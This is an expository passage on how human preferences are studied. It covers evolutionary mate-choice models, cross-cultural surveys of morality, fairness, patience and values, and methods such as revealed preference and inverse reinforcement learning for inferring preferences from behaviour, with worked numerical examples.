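distance = √[(ideal₁ − trait₁)² + (ideal₂ − trait₂)² + …]

Suppose someone's ideal partner scores 8 for kindness and 6 for looks. A candidate who scores 7 and 6 is at a distance of 1 from that ideal. A candidate who scores 10 and 9 is at a distance of about 3.6, so is less attractive under this rule, despite scoring higher on both. If people added up good qualities instead, they would prefer the second candidate.

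Conroy-Beam and Buss simulated 700 individuals, each with 23 traits and one of seven rules for choosing a mate. The two individuals most attracted to each other paired off first, then the next two, and so on. Those who chose mates with useful traits left more offspring, who inherited the rule. The distance rule spread best.

Conroy-Beam and colleagues then compared simulated populations with their 14,487 people. They gave everyone a "mate value", which measures how close a person comes to what the other sex wants on average. In all 45 countries, people with higher mate value had partners closer to their own ideals, wanted partners with higher mate value, and had partners with higher mate value. The average strengths of these relationships were 0.26, 0.38 and 0.35. The simulation with the distance rule reproduced the pattern better than simulations with five other rules, and did better overall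 than two models in which preferences play no part in choice. Individuals paired at random in both of these models, and in one they then changed their ideals to fit their partner. This change made them look satisfied but did not reproduce the advantages of high mate value.

This is evidence that mating is a competitive market in many societies, but it is weaker evidence that stated ideals guide people's choices. Eastwick, Finkel and Simpson (2019), in *Best Practices for Testing the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference-Matching*, list six ways in which people's ideals could come to resemble their partners without guiding their choice of partner. For example, attractive people tend to get attractive partners because everyone pursues them, and they also tend to think that the qualities they have themselves are important. They then have high standards and desirable partners who meet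 them, without having used those standards to choose. Neither of the two models without preferences includes this process. People may also develop a taste for whatever is common around them, as graduates do for education, or see in their partner the qualities they hoped for.

The distance measure also has the problem that, once corrected for, reduced the association in the worldwide test from 0.37 to 0.19. If people ask for 8 out of 10 on every trait and rate whoever they are with an 8, their preferences appear to be perfectly fulfilled. In the worldwide test, distance predicted romantic feelings about as well as the uncorrected measure did. Conroy-Beam and colleagues checked their results on couples in which both partners had answered, which reduces the influence of one person's flattering view of the other. But they measured only five traits, all widely desired, and acknowledge that studies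 following people from before they met their partners would be a more direct test.

The 189 Americans who found partners between surveys provide a small version of that test, and their ideals modestly predicted their feelings. The two research groups may disagree less than they seem to. Conroy-Beam and Buss expected people to judge a partner as a whole against their preferences, and the worldwide test found a small effect for 35 traits together but almost none for most traits alone. That supports a limited role for individual ideals, but not the predicted differences between men and women in how much weight they give to looks and earnings.

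### Men who cannot see

Men's interest in looks may have evolved because looks indicate fertility. Symons asked what this would mean for men who have never seen anyone. To investigate, Scheller and colleagues asked 38 blind and 56 sighted people to rate the importance of 33 characteristics in a partner. Just over half of the blind participants had been blind from birth or from the first six months of life.

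Sighted men cared more about looks than sighted women did, as in other surveys. Blind men cared much less about looks than sighted men did, and their ratings did not differ significantly from those of blind women. Blind and sighted women gave looks the same importance.

This shows that a preference with a good evolutionary explanation can depend heavily on experience, though the preference may still have evolved. An evolved mechanism that responds to visible signs of fertility would receive no input in a blind man, who might rely on other signs instead. Blind participants did give more importance to a pleasant voice. With only 19 blind men and 19 blind women, the study could also have missed a moderate difference between them.

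The blind women's interest in looks is harder to explain by direct perception, since they couldn't see their partners either. People can evidently learn to want a good-looking partner without being able to see one, and other people's opinions may be part of the reason. About 79% of blind women believed that a partner's appearance affected how others saw them, compared with 42% of blind men, and participants who believed this cared more about looks.

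Blind and sighted people gave status and resources similar importance, and in both groups women rated them higher than men did. A preference that does not depend on sight would produce this result, but so would an upbringing that teaches women to look for a provider. The finding is also not secure, because an earlier study found that blind people of both sexes cared less about status. Scheller and colleagues also cite evidence that the sex differences have been shrinking for decades, as men come to care more about a partner's status and women more about looks. Natural selection could not have changed people's preferences that quickly, so at least part of what surveys measure must come from the society people grow up in.

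## Comparing preferences across societies

If part of what people want in a partner depends on the society they grew up in, the same may be true of their other preferences. A theorist who reasons from humans' shared selection history can derive only the preferences, or responses to circumstances, that all humans share. How much of people's preferences this reasoning can account for depends on how alike people are.

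### Seven rules in sixty societies

Some of the best evidence that people are alike comes from morality. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) begin with game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each person's result depends on what others do. In some of these situations, everyone can gain by cooperating. They argue that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to recurring human problems of cooperation. They identify seven kinds of cooperation and derive a moral rule from each. For example, when two animals want the same territory, a fight may injure both, so both can gain if the newcomer gives way to the one already there. The human version of this solution is respect for property.

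The theory predicts that people everywhere will regard all seven kinds of behaviour as morally good, and will disapprove of one only when it gets in the way of a larger form of cooperation, as when thieves loyally help each other rob a bank.

To test this, Curry and colleagues used an archive of ethnographies, the accounts that anthropologists write after living with a people. They chose 60 societies from six regions of the world and collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms. Two of the researchers read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that the first two had found relevant. The two sets of codes agreed only moderately at first, and poorly on fairness, where the third reader had counted every kind of sharing. The three settled their differences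 by discussion.

Of the 962 moral judgements, 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired a person for stealing openly because it showed dominance. In seven other paragraphs, the Chuuk approved of respect for property.

| Rule | Societies with evidence of approval (out of 60) |
|---|---|
| Respect others' property | 54 |
| Help your family | 47 |
| Help your group | 44 |
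| Return favours and injuries | 43 |
| Respect your superiors | 35 |
| Be brave | 32 |
| Divide disputed resources fairly | 9 |

The low figure for fairness is probably a poor measure of how many societies value it. The researchers counted only cases where people divided something to settle or prevent a dispute, and the ethnographers had not set out to record these rules. The researchers also tended to find more of the seven rules in societies with more paragraphs in the archive.

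*Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) extended the work to 256 societies by using software to analyse the texts. It again found most of the rules in most societies and in every region, with minor differences between regions and between ways of making a living. The software analysed the same archive, so it could not correct for anything the ethnographers did not record.

### Was this an easy prediction?

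Few people would have expected to find a society that condemns parents for feeding their children, and a purely cultural explanation also predicts that such societies would be rare. A society that taught its members to neglect their relatives and betray their companions would probably not last long, whatever their genes. The theory allows for cultural solutions as well as biological ones. In a comment published with the paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom objected that the theory makes no specific claims about what is innate and what people learn, and said he was unsure what would falsify it.

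Some philosophers had predicted the opposite. John Locke wrote in 1690 that almost every moral principle was slighted or condemned in some society, and Jesse Prinz concluded in 2007 that moral universals are hard to find. The survey is good evidence against Locke, although its coding rules made favourable results easier to get. Any mention of "property rights" counted as approval of them. Reciprocity included both taking revenge and forgiving people who apologise, so a society that praised either one would have confirmed the prediction.

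Critics also pointed to moral rules that seem to have little to do with cooperation. Bloom mentioned rules about sex and the treatment of the dead. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban added the ban on selling kidneys, which prevents exchanges that both sides want. Curry and colleagues replied that corpses can spread disease, so disposing of them properly is a way of cooperating, and that many sexual rules may turn out to serve cooperation too. That may be right, but the theory rules out less with each rule that a theorist can trace to some cooperative benefit after the fact.

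The larger problem for studying preferences is that approving of something doesn't show whether a person ranks it above something else. The researchers could record only whether people approved of a behaviour, so they could not measure how strongly people held each rule or which rule took priority when two conflicted. They had the impression that some societies put family before group and others did the reverse. The philosopher David Wong gives a Chinese example. Confucius held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi held that a son should follow righteousness rather than his father. Even if both approved of family loyalty and respect for property, they would have given the son opposite advice.

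### Sharing a day's wages

In the ultimatum game, people weigh fairness against money. One player receives a sum and offers part of it to another. If the second player accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if not, neither gets anything. Two people who cared only about money, and knew this about each other, would agree on the smallest possible offer, because the second player would rather have a little than nothing. University students' offers typically average 40% to 45% of the sum, and they refuse offers of 20% about half the time.

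*‘Economic Man’ in Cross-cultural Perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports field experiments with the game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers. The players were anonymous to each other and played once, for at least a day's wages.

Players in every society departed from the selfish model's predictions, but their behaviour varied much more than students' behaviour does. Average offers ranged from about 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to about 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Tsimane of Bolivia accepted all 70 offers, although nearly half were for 30% or less. The Hadza of Tanzania refused about a quarter of offers. The Au and Gnau of New Guinea refused offers of more than half about as often as low ones.

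An earlier paper by the same team, *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), connects this behaviour with everyday customs. In much of New Guinea, accepting a large gift puts a person in the giver's debt, so a generous offer from a stranger can be unwelcome. Aché hunters in Paraguay leave their catch at the edge of camp for others to find and share, and 94% of Aché players offered more than 40%. Differences in how the researchers ran the game probably do not explain the results. One researcher used the same procedure with two peoples of Ecuador, yet the Quichua offered 25% on average and the Achuar 43%.

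The team ranked the societies by how much people gained from cooperating outside the family, and by a combination of market trade, settlement size and political complexity. A Lamalera whaling canoe needs a crew of a dozen or more, whereas a Machiguenga family produces nearly everything it needs. Average offers were higher where people gained more from cooperation and where markets and settlements were larger. The two rankings together accounted for 47% of the variation in average offers. The players' sex, age, education and wealth explained very little.

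The 47% figure refers to differences between the averages of societies. A player's society accounted for only about 12% of the variation in individual offers, and most of it was among people in the same society. The two rankings therefore explain roughly 6% of the differences between individual players. The rankings were also subjective, because the field researchers produced them by standing in a line and comparing the societies they studied with those of the researchers beside them. The study can't show whether sharing or cooperative work came first, since people who already share readily may find it easier to hunt whales together.

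Offers also depend on what people expect, since a selfish player who fears a refusal may offer half. In three societies, the researchers removed that fear with a version of the game in which the second player could not refuse. The average gift was 31% among the Orma of Kenya, compared with 44% in the ultimatum game; 32% among the Tsimane, compared with 37%; and 20% among the Hadza, compared with 33%. Fear of refusal may therefore explain part of the offers, but people in all three societies gave away a good deal without it.

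### Patience and risk in 76 countries

For *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (2018), Falk, Becker and colleagues surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries that contain about 90% of the world's population. They measured patience, willingness to take risks, altruism, readiness to return favours, readiness to punish unfairness, and trust, which is at least partly a belief about other people. They had tested many questions and kept those that best predicted how people behaved in experiments with real money. To measure patience, interviewers asked whether people would rather have one sum today or a larger sum in a year. They then adjusted the larger sum over five questions to find the amount at which the person no longer cared which they got.

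Countries differed considerably. The ten most patient were all in Western Europe or the English-speaking world, and the ten most willing to take risks were all in Africa or the Middle East. But most of the variation was within countries. Differences between countries made up only 13.5% of the total variation in patience, and less for the other measures, down to 7% for punishing unfairness.

Some of the variation within countries is noise, because the same person may answer differently on another day. Falk and colleagues say that when people answer single questions of this kind twice, their answers typically correlate at 0.5 to 0.6. If half of the variation in scores were noise, the countries' share of the real variation in patience would double to 27%, but most of it would still be within countries. But people in different countries may understand a translated question differently, which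 would make the countries look less alike than they are.

Rogers's evolutionary model of patience implied that young adults should be less patient than their elders. The survey partly fits this prediction in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, where people become more patient until middle age and then less so. In the other countries, young adults are the most patient, and patience declines steadily with age. A single survey cannot separate the effect of age from the effect of the conditions people were born into. Even so, the difference between the two groups of countries is not what we would expect if selection had given everyone the same age pattern.

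Attitudes to risk were more uniform. In 95% of countries, women were less willing than men to take risks, and the average difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation. A shared evolved psychology could produce a pattern this widespread, but so could differences between men's and women's lives that recur in most societies.

### What twins can show

Twin studies compare identical twins with fraternal ones to estimate how much of the variation within a population is due to genes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that patience scores correlate at 0.40 between identical twins and 0.25 between fraternal twins. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, the gap of 0.15 comes from the half of the varying genes that fraternal twins don't share. Doubling it gives a heritability of 0.30, meaning that genetic differences account for 30% of the variation in scores. Another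 10% comes from the upbringing that twins share, and the remaining 60% from their separate experiences and measurement noise.

In experiments with Swedish twins, the heritability of generosity and risk-taking was about a fifth. This suggests that genes help explain why two people from the same town differ, but it does not show that natural selection favoured the difference. Tooby and Cosmides regard most heritable differences in personality as genetic noise or by-products.

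Genes can also be important to a trait that has low heritability. Genes build hands, but nearly everyone is born with two, and most people who have fewer lost one in an accident, so the number of hands has a heritability close to zero. Similarly, if selection had given everyone an identical concern for their children, a twin study would find no heritability for it. Curry and colleagues predict that views on each of their seven rules will be moderately heritable if evolved adaptations underlie them. Moderate heritability would be compatible with their theory, but the theory does not require it.

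Heritability within a country cannot explain differences between countries. Height is highly heritable, yet South Koreans are on average taller than North Koreans, mainly because they have eaten better.

### Values that changed within decades

The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries the same questions since 1981. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries up to 2022. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% in their first survey to 18% in the latest, while in Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%. On a scale where 1 means divorce is always justifiable, the Australian average rose from 0.45 to 0.74, and the Pakistani average rose only from 0.10 to 0.15. Countries grew further apart on 27 of the 40 values analysed, and their differences over homosexuality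 more than doubled.

These changes, like the shrinking sex differences in what people want from a partner, came too quickly for natural selection to explain. Social and economic change is a much more likely cause. *Cultures and Persons*, a review of research on cultural differences, reports that values favouring personal freedom rose in almost all the nations in one analysis, and fastest in knowledge-based economies. Jackson and Medvedev found less change in Asia and Africa, where support for the most divergent of these values was stable on average.

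Some of these changes may be in what people are willing to say. As a society becomes more tolerant of homosexuality, people who already accepted it may feel freer to tell an interviewer so. Private preferences would then have changed less than the answers did, but answers given in one decade would still be a poor guide to what people will say in another.

### One evolved psychology in different conditions

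Evolutionary psychologists can reply that differences like these do not require different genes. Two people with the same capacity to tan will have different skin colours if one works outdoors and the other in an office. Similarly, selection may have given all humans a psychology that produces different preferences in different conditions. Evolutionary psychologists call the resulting differences between societies "evoked culture". Jackson and Medvedev list food scarcity, crowding, climate and infectious disease among the conditions that might shape preferences, and note that values can change quickly when these conditions do.

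Curry and colleagues similarly suggest that people give priority to the moral rules for whichever kinds of cooperation benefit them most. In the societies they studied, people may have dealt more often with relatives and high-status neighbours than with strangers of equal standing. This might explain why ethnographers recorded more about duties to family and elders than about fairness.

The reply is reasonable, but showing that variation and rapid change are compatible with an evolved psychology is much weaker than predicting them. Evolutionary models gave Jackson and Medvedev no clear forecast of whether the world's values would converge. People around the world increasingly eat the same foods and use the same products, but nobody has established whether their environments have become more alike overall.

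To predict a society's preferences in this way, a theorist has to know which conditions the evolved mechanism responds to, at what age, in which direction and how strongly, and then measure those conditions in the society. The direction alone can be hard to work out. Someone who has often gone hungry might hoard food, or might share it so that others will help in the next shortage. Trading with strangers might teach people to deal fairly or to bargain hard. Henrich and colleagues had to run ultimatum games to find out that offers were higher where people traded more. In practice, theorists learn the strength of such responses by observing living people, so a theory of evoked culture needs behavioural data as well as evolutionary theory.

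Researchers also need a way to tell evoked preferences from learned ones. Hadza in the largest camp offered 40% on average, and those in smaller camps 27%. Either an evolved response to group size or a difference in customs between camps could explain this. Migrants could help separate the two. If a preference responds to present conditions, people should change soon after they move, even if they keep to themselves. If it depends on conditions in childhood, adult migrants should keep their old preference while their children develop a new one. The children may also pick up the preference from schoolmates, so researchers would need to compare families who live in the same conditions but belong to different communities.

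## Inferring hidden preferences from choices

Researchers who compare societies treat what people do as a sign of what they want, but behaviour rarely shows preferences directly. A player who offers half the money in an ultimatum game, for example, may care about fairness or may fear a refusal. To infer a hidden preference from a choice, a researcher has to assume something about how people choose.

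### Revealed preference and random utility

In 1948 the economist Paul Samuelson derived people's preferences from their purchases by assuming that they choose rationally. If Ann buys cake for £4 when she could have bought fruit salad for £3, she reveals that she prefers the cake to the fruit salad plus £1. But if she buys the fruit salad the next day at the same prices, her choices contradict each other, and people often choose inconsistently in this way.

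Random utility models allow for it. They split the value of each option into a stable part and a part that varies from one occasion to the next. Under a standard assumption about the varying part, the chance that Ann orders cake follows the logit formula:

P(cake) = e^(αc) / (e^(αc) + e^(αf))

Here c and f are the stable values she places on cake and fruit salad, and α measures how consistently she picks the better option. If α is zero she might as well toss a coin, and if it is very large she almost always takes whichever she values more. Dividing her chance of choosing cake by her chance of choosing fruit salad, and taking the natural logarithm, gives

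ln [P(cake) / P(fruit salad)] = α(c − f)

Suppose Ann orders cake rather than fruit salad on 80 visits out of 100 when they cost the same. Her odds of choosing cake are 4 to 1, so α(c − f), the log of those odds, is about 1.39. That figure depends on both how much she prefers cake and how consistently she chooses. If Ben orders cake on 60 visits out of 100, his figure is about 0.41, and he may like cake less than Ann does or just be more erratic. Changing the prices can distinguish these explanations. If both of them split their orders evenly once cake costs £1 more, they both value it at £1 more than fruit salad, and Ben is more erratic.

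Ann's choices can vary without any randomness in Ann herself. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists usually attribute such variation to things the person knows and the researcher doesn't, such as whether she missed lunch. Someone who always takes what suits her best can therefore look inconsistent to the researcher.

A record of past choices is often enough to predict similar choices in future, and large models do this without inferring preferences. Preferences are most useful when conditions change in ways the record does not cover. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and because the rate had hardly varied, past data could not show what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe how economists used Danish car owners' behaviour under the high tax to estimate their preferences, then simulated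 other rates. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol left most citizens better off, raised revenue and cut emissions.

### Working backwards from a plan

Many actions make sense only as steps towards a goal. A man might leave his office, walk past one café and enter another three minutes further on. Inverse planning means starting from an assumption about how people plan and looking for goals that would make steps like these likely. Computer scientists call one version inverse reinforcement learning and use "reward" for the number that measures how much a person wants each outcome.

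Suppose each minute of walking lowers the man's utility by 1 unit, and α is 1. If he likes the further café 5 units more, it is still 2 units better after subtracting the extra walk, and the logit formula gives an 88% chance that he goes there. If he likes the cafés equally, the chance is 5%. An observer who thought these two possibilities equally likely, and then saw him go to the further café, should be 95% sure that he likes it more. But if he doesn't know about the nearer café, his walk is no evidence about how he would rank them.

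The method works on a large scale. Rawat and Rust report that researchers used 110 million trips from Google Maps to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on these estimates improved route quality by 16% to 24%.

Even a correct assumption about how someone plans leaves gaps in what their choices reveal. One is that many different rewards produce exactly the same plans (*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, 2026). Imagine that Ann gains 5 units of pleasure whenever she enters a park and loses 5 whenever she leaves it. If we ignore any discount for delay, these cancel out over every complete trip to work, so her route can't show whether she has these feelings. Researchers usually handle this by fixing some of the reward values by convention.

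Choices can also differ from preferences when people are still finding out what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider a film service watching a customer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. They assume only that the customer's choices become, on average, as good as always picking the best option. The service can then do nearly as well as the customer by copying the latest choice. But no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of how much the customer values each genre, because watching only thrillers doesn't show whether the customer likes comedies almost as much or far less.

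We can recover the strengths of the customer's preferences if they keep choosing according to the logit formula, with a known α and an increasingly accurate idea of their own tastes. How often they choose a comedy then shows roughly how close comedies come to thrillers in their preferences. If they always chose their favourite genre, their choices would reveal only which genre that was.

### Three explanations of one slice of cake

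Preferences are much harder to infer when researchers do not know how the person plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a combination of a reward and a planner. The reward gives a number to each action in each situation. The planner, which includes all the person's reasoning, habits and biases, turns those numbers into behaviour, which is all an observer sees.

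Suppose Ann orders cake when she could have had fruit salad. At least three combinations fit.

| Ann's character | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit salad | Planner | What she orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher number | Cake |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower number | Cake |
| Habitual | 0 | 0 | Orders cake whatever the numbers | Cake |

A rational Ann wants cake and orders it. An anti-rational Ann would rather avoid cake but reliably does the opposite of what she wants. A habitual Ann has no preference and orders cake out of habit. A friend who believed Ann was rational would bring her cake, which would be the worse choice if she were anti-rational.

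Watching Ann for longer doesn't help, because even a complete list of what she would do in every possible situation fits many different rewards. If we give 1 to each action on the list and 0 to every other action, a planner that picks the action with the highest number will reproduce the list. If we reverse the signs, a planner that picks the action with the lowest number will reproduce it too. A planner that ignores the numbers and follows the list will fit any reward we assign her.

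In Bayes' rule, P(choice | preference) has no definite value until someone specifies how the person chooses. This problem is more serious than that of distinguishing a weak preference from an erratic chooser, which a change in prices could solve. Armstrong and Mindermann compare it to David Hume's point that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be without a further assumption.

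### Can simplicity decide?

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work for inferring preferences from choices. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that would write it out.

Even the shortest program that reproduced all of Ann's choices would be very long. A full explanation of her choices can't be much shorter, because running it would also produce the choices. Each of the three explanations in the table can be extended to everything she does by adding only a line or two to that program. All three are therefore about as simple as a full explanation of her choices can be.

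Her friends would give a different account, perhaps that she loves cake but underestimates how much she will regret a second slice. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that any such account is longer, because it also has to specify which of her choices are mistakes and how bad each one is. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include how much of each person's bid for each product was due to bias.

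This part of the argument is a conjecture. If Ann's brain works by combining drives with beliefs, the shortest program that reproduces her choices might describe those drives and beliefs. Simplicity would then favour her friends' account over the list of habits. But it would still not settle whether she wants what her friends think she wants or the opposite, because reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner reverse it back takes hardly any extra code.

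Under a strict simplicity rule, a little extra code still counts against an explanation. If each additional binary digit halves an explanation's probability, ten of them make it about a thousand times less likely. But which explanation needs the extra digits depends on the programming language. In a language built around penalties instead of rewards, the reversed account might be the shorter one, and nobody would take that as evidence about Ann.

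Someone who could predict everything Ann would ever do would still not know which of her actions were mistakes. Physics is different, because a physicist who could predict the result of every possible experiment would have little left to find out. This difference answers the objection that the argument would also undermine physics, where a physicist could explain the universe with a "law" that just lists everything that happens.

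Nobody seriously suspects Ann of wanting the reverse of everything she chooses. But the same reasoning also applies to a single kind of choice, where the rival explanations can all be believable. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) mentions a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An observer who saw only the smoking could not tell this person from someone who enjoys it and has no wish to stop.

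### How people manage to read each other

People constantly infer each other's preferences. We guess that a colleague wants to go home and act on the guess, and the colleague often confirms it. Anyone who claims that behaviour can't reveal preferences has to explain why such guesses are often right.

Armstrong answers that people supply the missing assumptions themselves. Humans have evolved mental modules that infer what others want, and further modules that use those inferences to predict what others will do. The modules differ little from person to person, so two observers watching Ann usually reach the same conclusion about what she wants, and Ann reaches a similar one when she applies her own module to herself. Armstrong accepts that preferences follow from behaviour given these shared assumptions, but maintains that they do not follow without them.

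This explains the agreement but also makes it weaker evidence. If Ann and her observers all use the same kind of module, they may share its mistakes, and asking more people will not reveal them. Successful predictions do count against treating Ann as just a list of habits. A friend who thinks that she likes sweet things can predict what she will order in an ice-cream shop she has never visited, which can't be done from a list of her past orders alone. But someone who thought that Ann hated sweet things and always did the opposite of what she wanted would make the same prediction.

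Armstrong also expects the modules to work well only in typical situations. They are also not identical everywhere. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study they cite, people disagreed about which answer to a puzzle about gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

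Evolution therefore has a second role in the study of preferences. The critic on LessWrong used it to say what people want, while on Armstrong's account it helps to explain the assumptions that let anyone infer wants from behaviour. A theorist might go further and use evolution to decide when to trust people's choices. Our ancestors had long practice at finding food and choosing companions, so the theorist could assume that people pursue their goals fairly well in these matters and make more mistakes with unfamiliar ones, such as compound interest.

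Selection acts on behaviour, which limits its use as evidence about preferences. A creature that hated food but always did the opposite of what it wanted would eat as much as a hungry one and leave as many offspring. Ruling out such a creature takes some knowledge of how brains work. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider reinterpreting apparent biases as efficient ways of thinking in ancestral environments. They judge this extremely difficult in practice, and object that it wrongly assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

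Another way to obtain the missing assumption is to study people whose goals are already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes using such cases to learn how goals lead to behaviour, then applying the result where the goals are unknown. Experimenters could, for example, pay people to reach a target and record the mistakes they make. But the experimenters have to assume that the payment determines what those people want, and that people pursue their own goals in the same way as assigned ones.

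### Doughnuts, detours and temptation

Evans and colleagues built a model that includes some of the assumptions people make about each other. Its planners can hold false beliefs, and they can be inconsistent over time because the model divides the value of anything d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. With k equal to 1 and steps of one day, a planner prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 today. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days only $3.23, so the planner prefers to wait for the larger sum. On day 30, the planner switches and takes the $100.

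Temptation works in the same way. Suppose a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 10 to a walker if she can eat it immediately, and a doughnut is worth 6. The café is six minutes away, and she passes a doughnut shop after four. At the start, the café meal is worth 10/7, or about 1.43, and the doughnut 6/5, or 1.2, so she heads for the café. At the shop door, the doughnut is worth 6 and the café meal, still two minutes away, is worth only about 3.33, so she buys a doughnut.

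Evans and colleagues call this walker naive, because she doesn't foresee that she will change her mind. A sophisticated walker knows that she will give in at the door. If a seven-minute route avoids the shop, she takes it, since the meal is still worth 1.25 to her at the start. An observer who assumed that people always plan consistently would conclude that the naive walker preferred doughnuts and that the sophisticated one enjoyed a longer walk.

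To infer walkers' preferences, the researchers gave a computer a range of possible planners with different preferences, beliefs and degrees of impatience. The computer used Bayes' rule to calculate which combinations made a walker's route most likely. The researchers then compared its results with the conclusions of people who saw the same routes on a simple map.

In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew the area and had gone to the vegetarian café on earlier trips, then rated several explanations of a new trip. Those who saw the walker end up with a doughnut rated giving in to temptation highest, and those who saw the detour rated avoiding temptation highest.

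In the second experiment, 71 people saw one of the two routes without this background and wrote their own explanations. False beliefs and simple preferences now came up more often than temptation. Some people suggested that the walker had not known about a nearer doughnut shop, or had set out for a noodle shop without realising it was closed. The three most plausible kinds of explanation for each route were the same for the model and the participants.

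In the last experiment, 50 people saw three trips by the same walker, two ending with doughnuts and one with the detour to the café. Although the walker had chosen doughnuts twice as often, 54% of participants concluded that the walker preferred the café. The model gave this conclusion a probability of 59%.

The two percentages are close, but one is a share of people and the other is a degree of confidence. The paper reports a 7-point margin of error for the 54%, so opinion may have been evenly split. (If each person gave a single answer, the usual margin would be about 14 points.) The clearer finding is that roughly half the participants declined to treat the most frequent choice as the preferred one, and the model can represent their reasons.

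None of the experiments could check whether the participants were right, because the walker was a figure on a map and had no preferences. The experiments show that a model with suitable assumptions can reproduce some human judgements about other people. If those judgements are wrong, the model's output will be wrong too. Evans and colleagues say that finding a standard other than human judgement is one of their priorities for further work.

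### Is there a preference to find?

We have one reason to hope for a better standard: a preference may be a real state of a person's mind. If it is, evidence about how someone reached a decision could settle questions about their preferences that their actions alone can't.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game between Alice and Bob. Alice holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls, matching his bet so that they compare hands. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and believe, based on his confidence, that she will probably lose. The same call is consistent with opposite goals and opposite beliefs about who will win.

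An observer who could see whether Alice's decision depended on the cards or on Bob's manner would know which explanation was right. Watching her play when she already knew Bob's hand might also settle the question. Activity inside a real brain is hard to interpret because nobody has labelled the parts. Researchers found that dopamine neurons in monkeys followed the value of juice, but they had to infer that value from the monkeys' choices. Such findings narrow the possibilities, but interpreting them still requires assumptions about behaviour.

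Many economists treat preferences as a convenient summary of choices. On this view, there may be no fact about whether Ann is rational with one reward or anti-rational with its negative, just as there is no fact about whether a temperature is really in Celsius or Fahrenheit. That is good enough for predicting the demand for cake. But if a preference is only a summary of what someone does, the smoker who wishes to quit cannot be acting against their own preferences, because the view no longer distinguishes mistakes from preferences.

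A more radical view is that people construct their preferences as they go along. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people act by completing patterns learned from their culture, much as a language model continues a text. In effect, people ask themselves what someone like them does in a situation like this. In one example, a hungry woman who likes apples sees an apple and a banana. She would probably eat the apple, but if she remembers that a friend asked her to save it for him, she eats the banana. Her preference at that moment results from what she notices and remembers.

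Some evidence supports this view. People are unlikely to have a fixed price in mind for a product if irrelevant digits can change what they will pay. Leibo and colleagues also cite a study of expert Hadza bow makers, who did not know some of the trade-offs in bow design and often justified their choices by saying that this was the Hadza way. Someone who used inverse planning on those bows might conclude that the makers had weighed one feature against another, when they had followed a tradition that works.

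Leibo and colleagues object that revealed preference and inverse reinforcement learning assume a fixed reward, so neither can account for a person whose taste shifts from rock to electronic music. This criticism is fair for the simplest versions of these methods, but researchers can let preferences depend on circumstances, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues model people who are still discovering what they prefer. The woman in the example also starts out hungry and fond of apples. The theory explains how these facts combine with a friend's request, but not why hunger makes her want food.

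Leibo and colleagues say that their theory explains the same behaviour as rational choice theory and is preferable because it is simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann warn about this kind of argument, because theories that fit the same behaviour can still describe what is going on inside a person differently. A network containing most of a culture also may not be simpler than a list of preferences.

The three views may suit different cases. Hunger has a well-understood bodily basis and persists across situations, so it is reasonable to regard it as a real state that causes behaviour. Someone deciding how much to pay for an unfamiliar bottle of wine is more plausibly making up a price on the spot. Most disputes about human values, including the one about altruism, concern preferences that fall between these two cases.

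### The rescuer's error or preference

The critic on LessWrong dismissed dying for strangers as an error of judgment. The act alone can't show whether that is right, but other evidence can make it more or less likely.

The most useful question is what the rescuer believed. Suppose she runs a risk q of dying in order to raise a stranger's chance of survival by s, and that she values the stranger's life at w times her own. If nothing else matters to her, the attempt is worth making when

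w × s > q

If she knowingly accepts a 10% risk to raise the stranger's chance by 50 percentage points, w must be more than 0.2, so she values her own life at less than five times the stranger's. The critic thought that people value their own lives at least ten times as much. But if she believed that the risk was only 1%, w only has to be more than 0.02, and she could value her own life almost fifty times as much and still attempt the rescue. Her death would then result from misjudging the river, much as someone might eat a poisonous mushroom because they thought it was safe.

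Researchers could also test whether people attempt more rescues when the danger is lower or the chance of success is higher. People who are weighing the stranger's life against their own should do so, but a rescuer acting in blind panic would respond much less to these changes. Rescues that nobody else will hear about would help to separate concern for the stranger from another preference, the desire for admiration.

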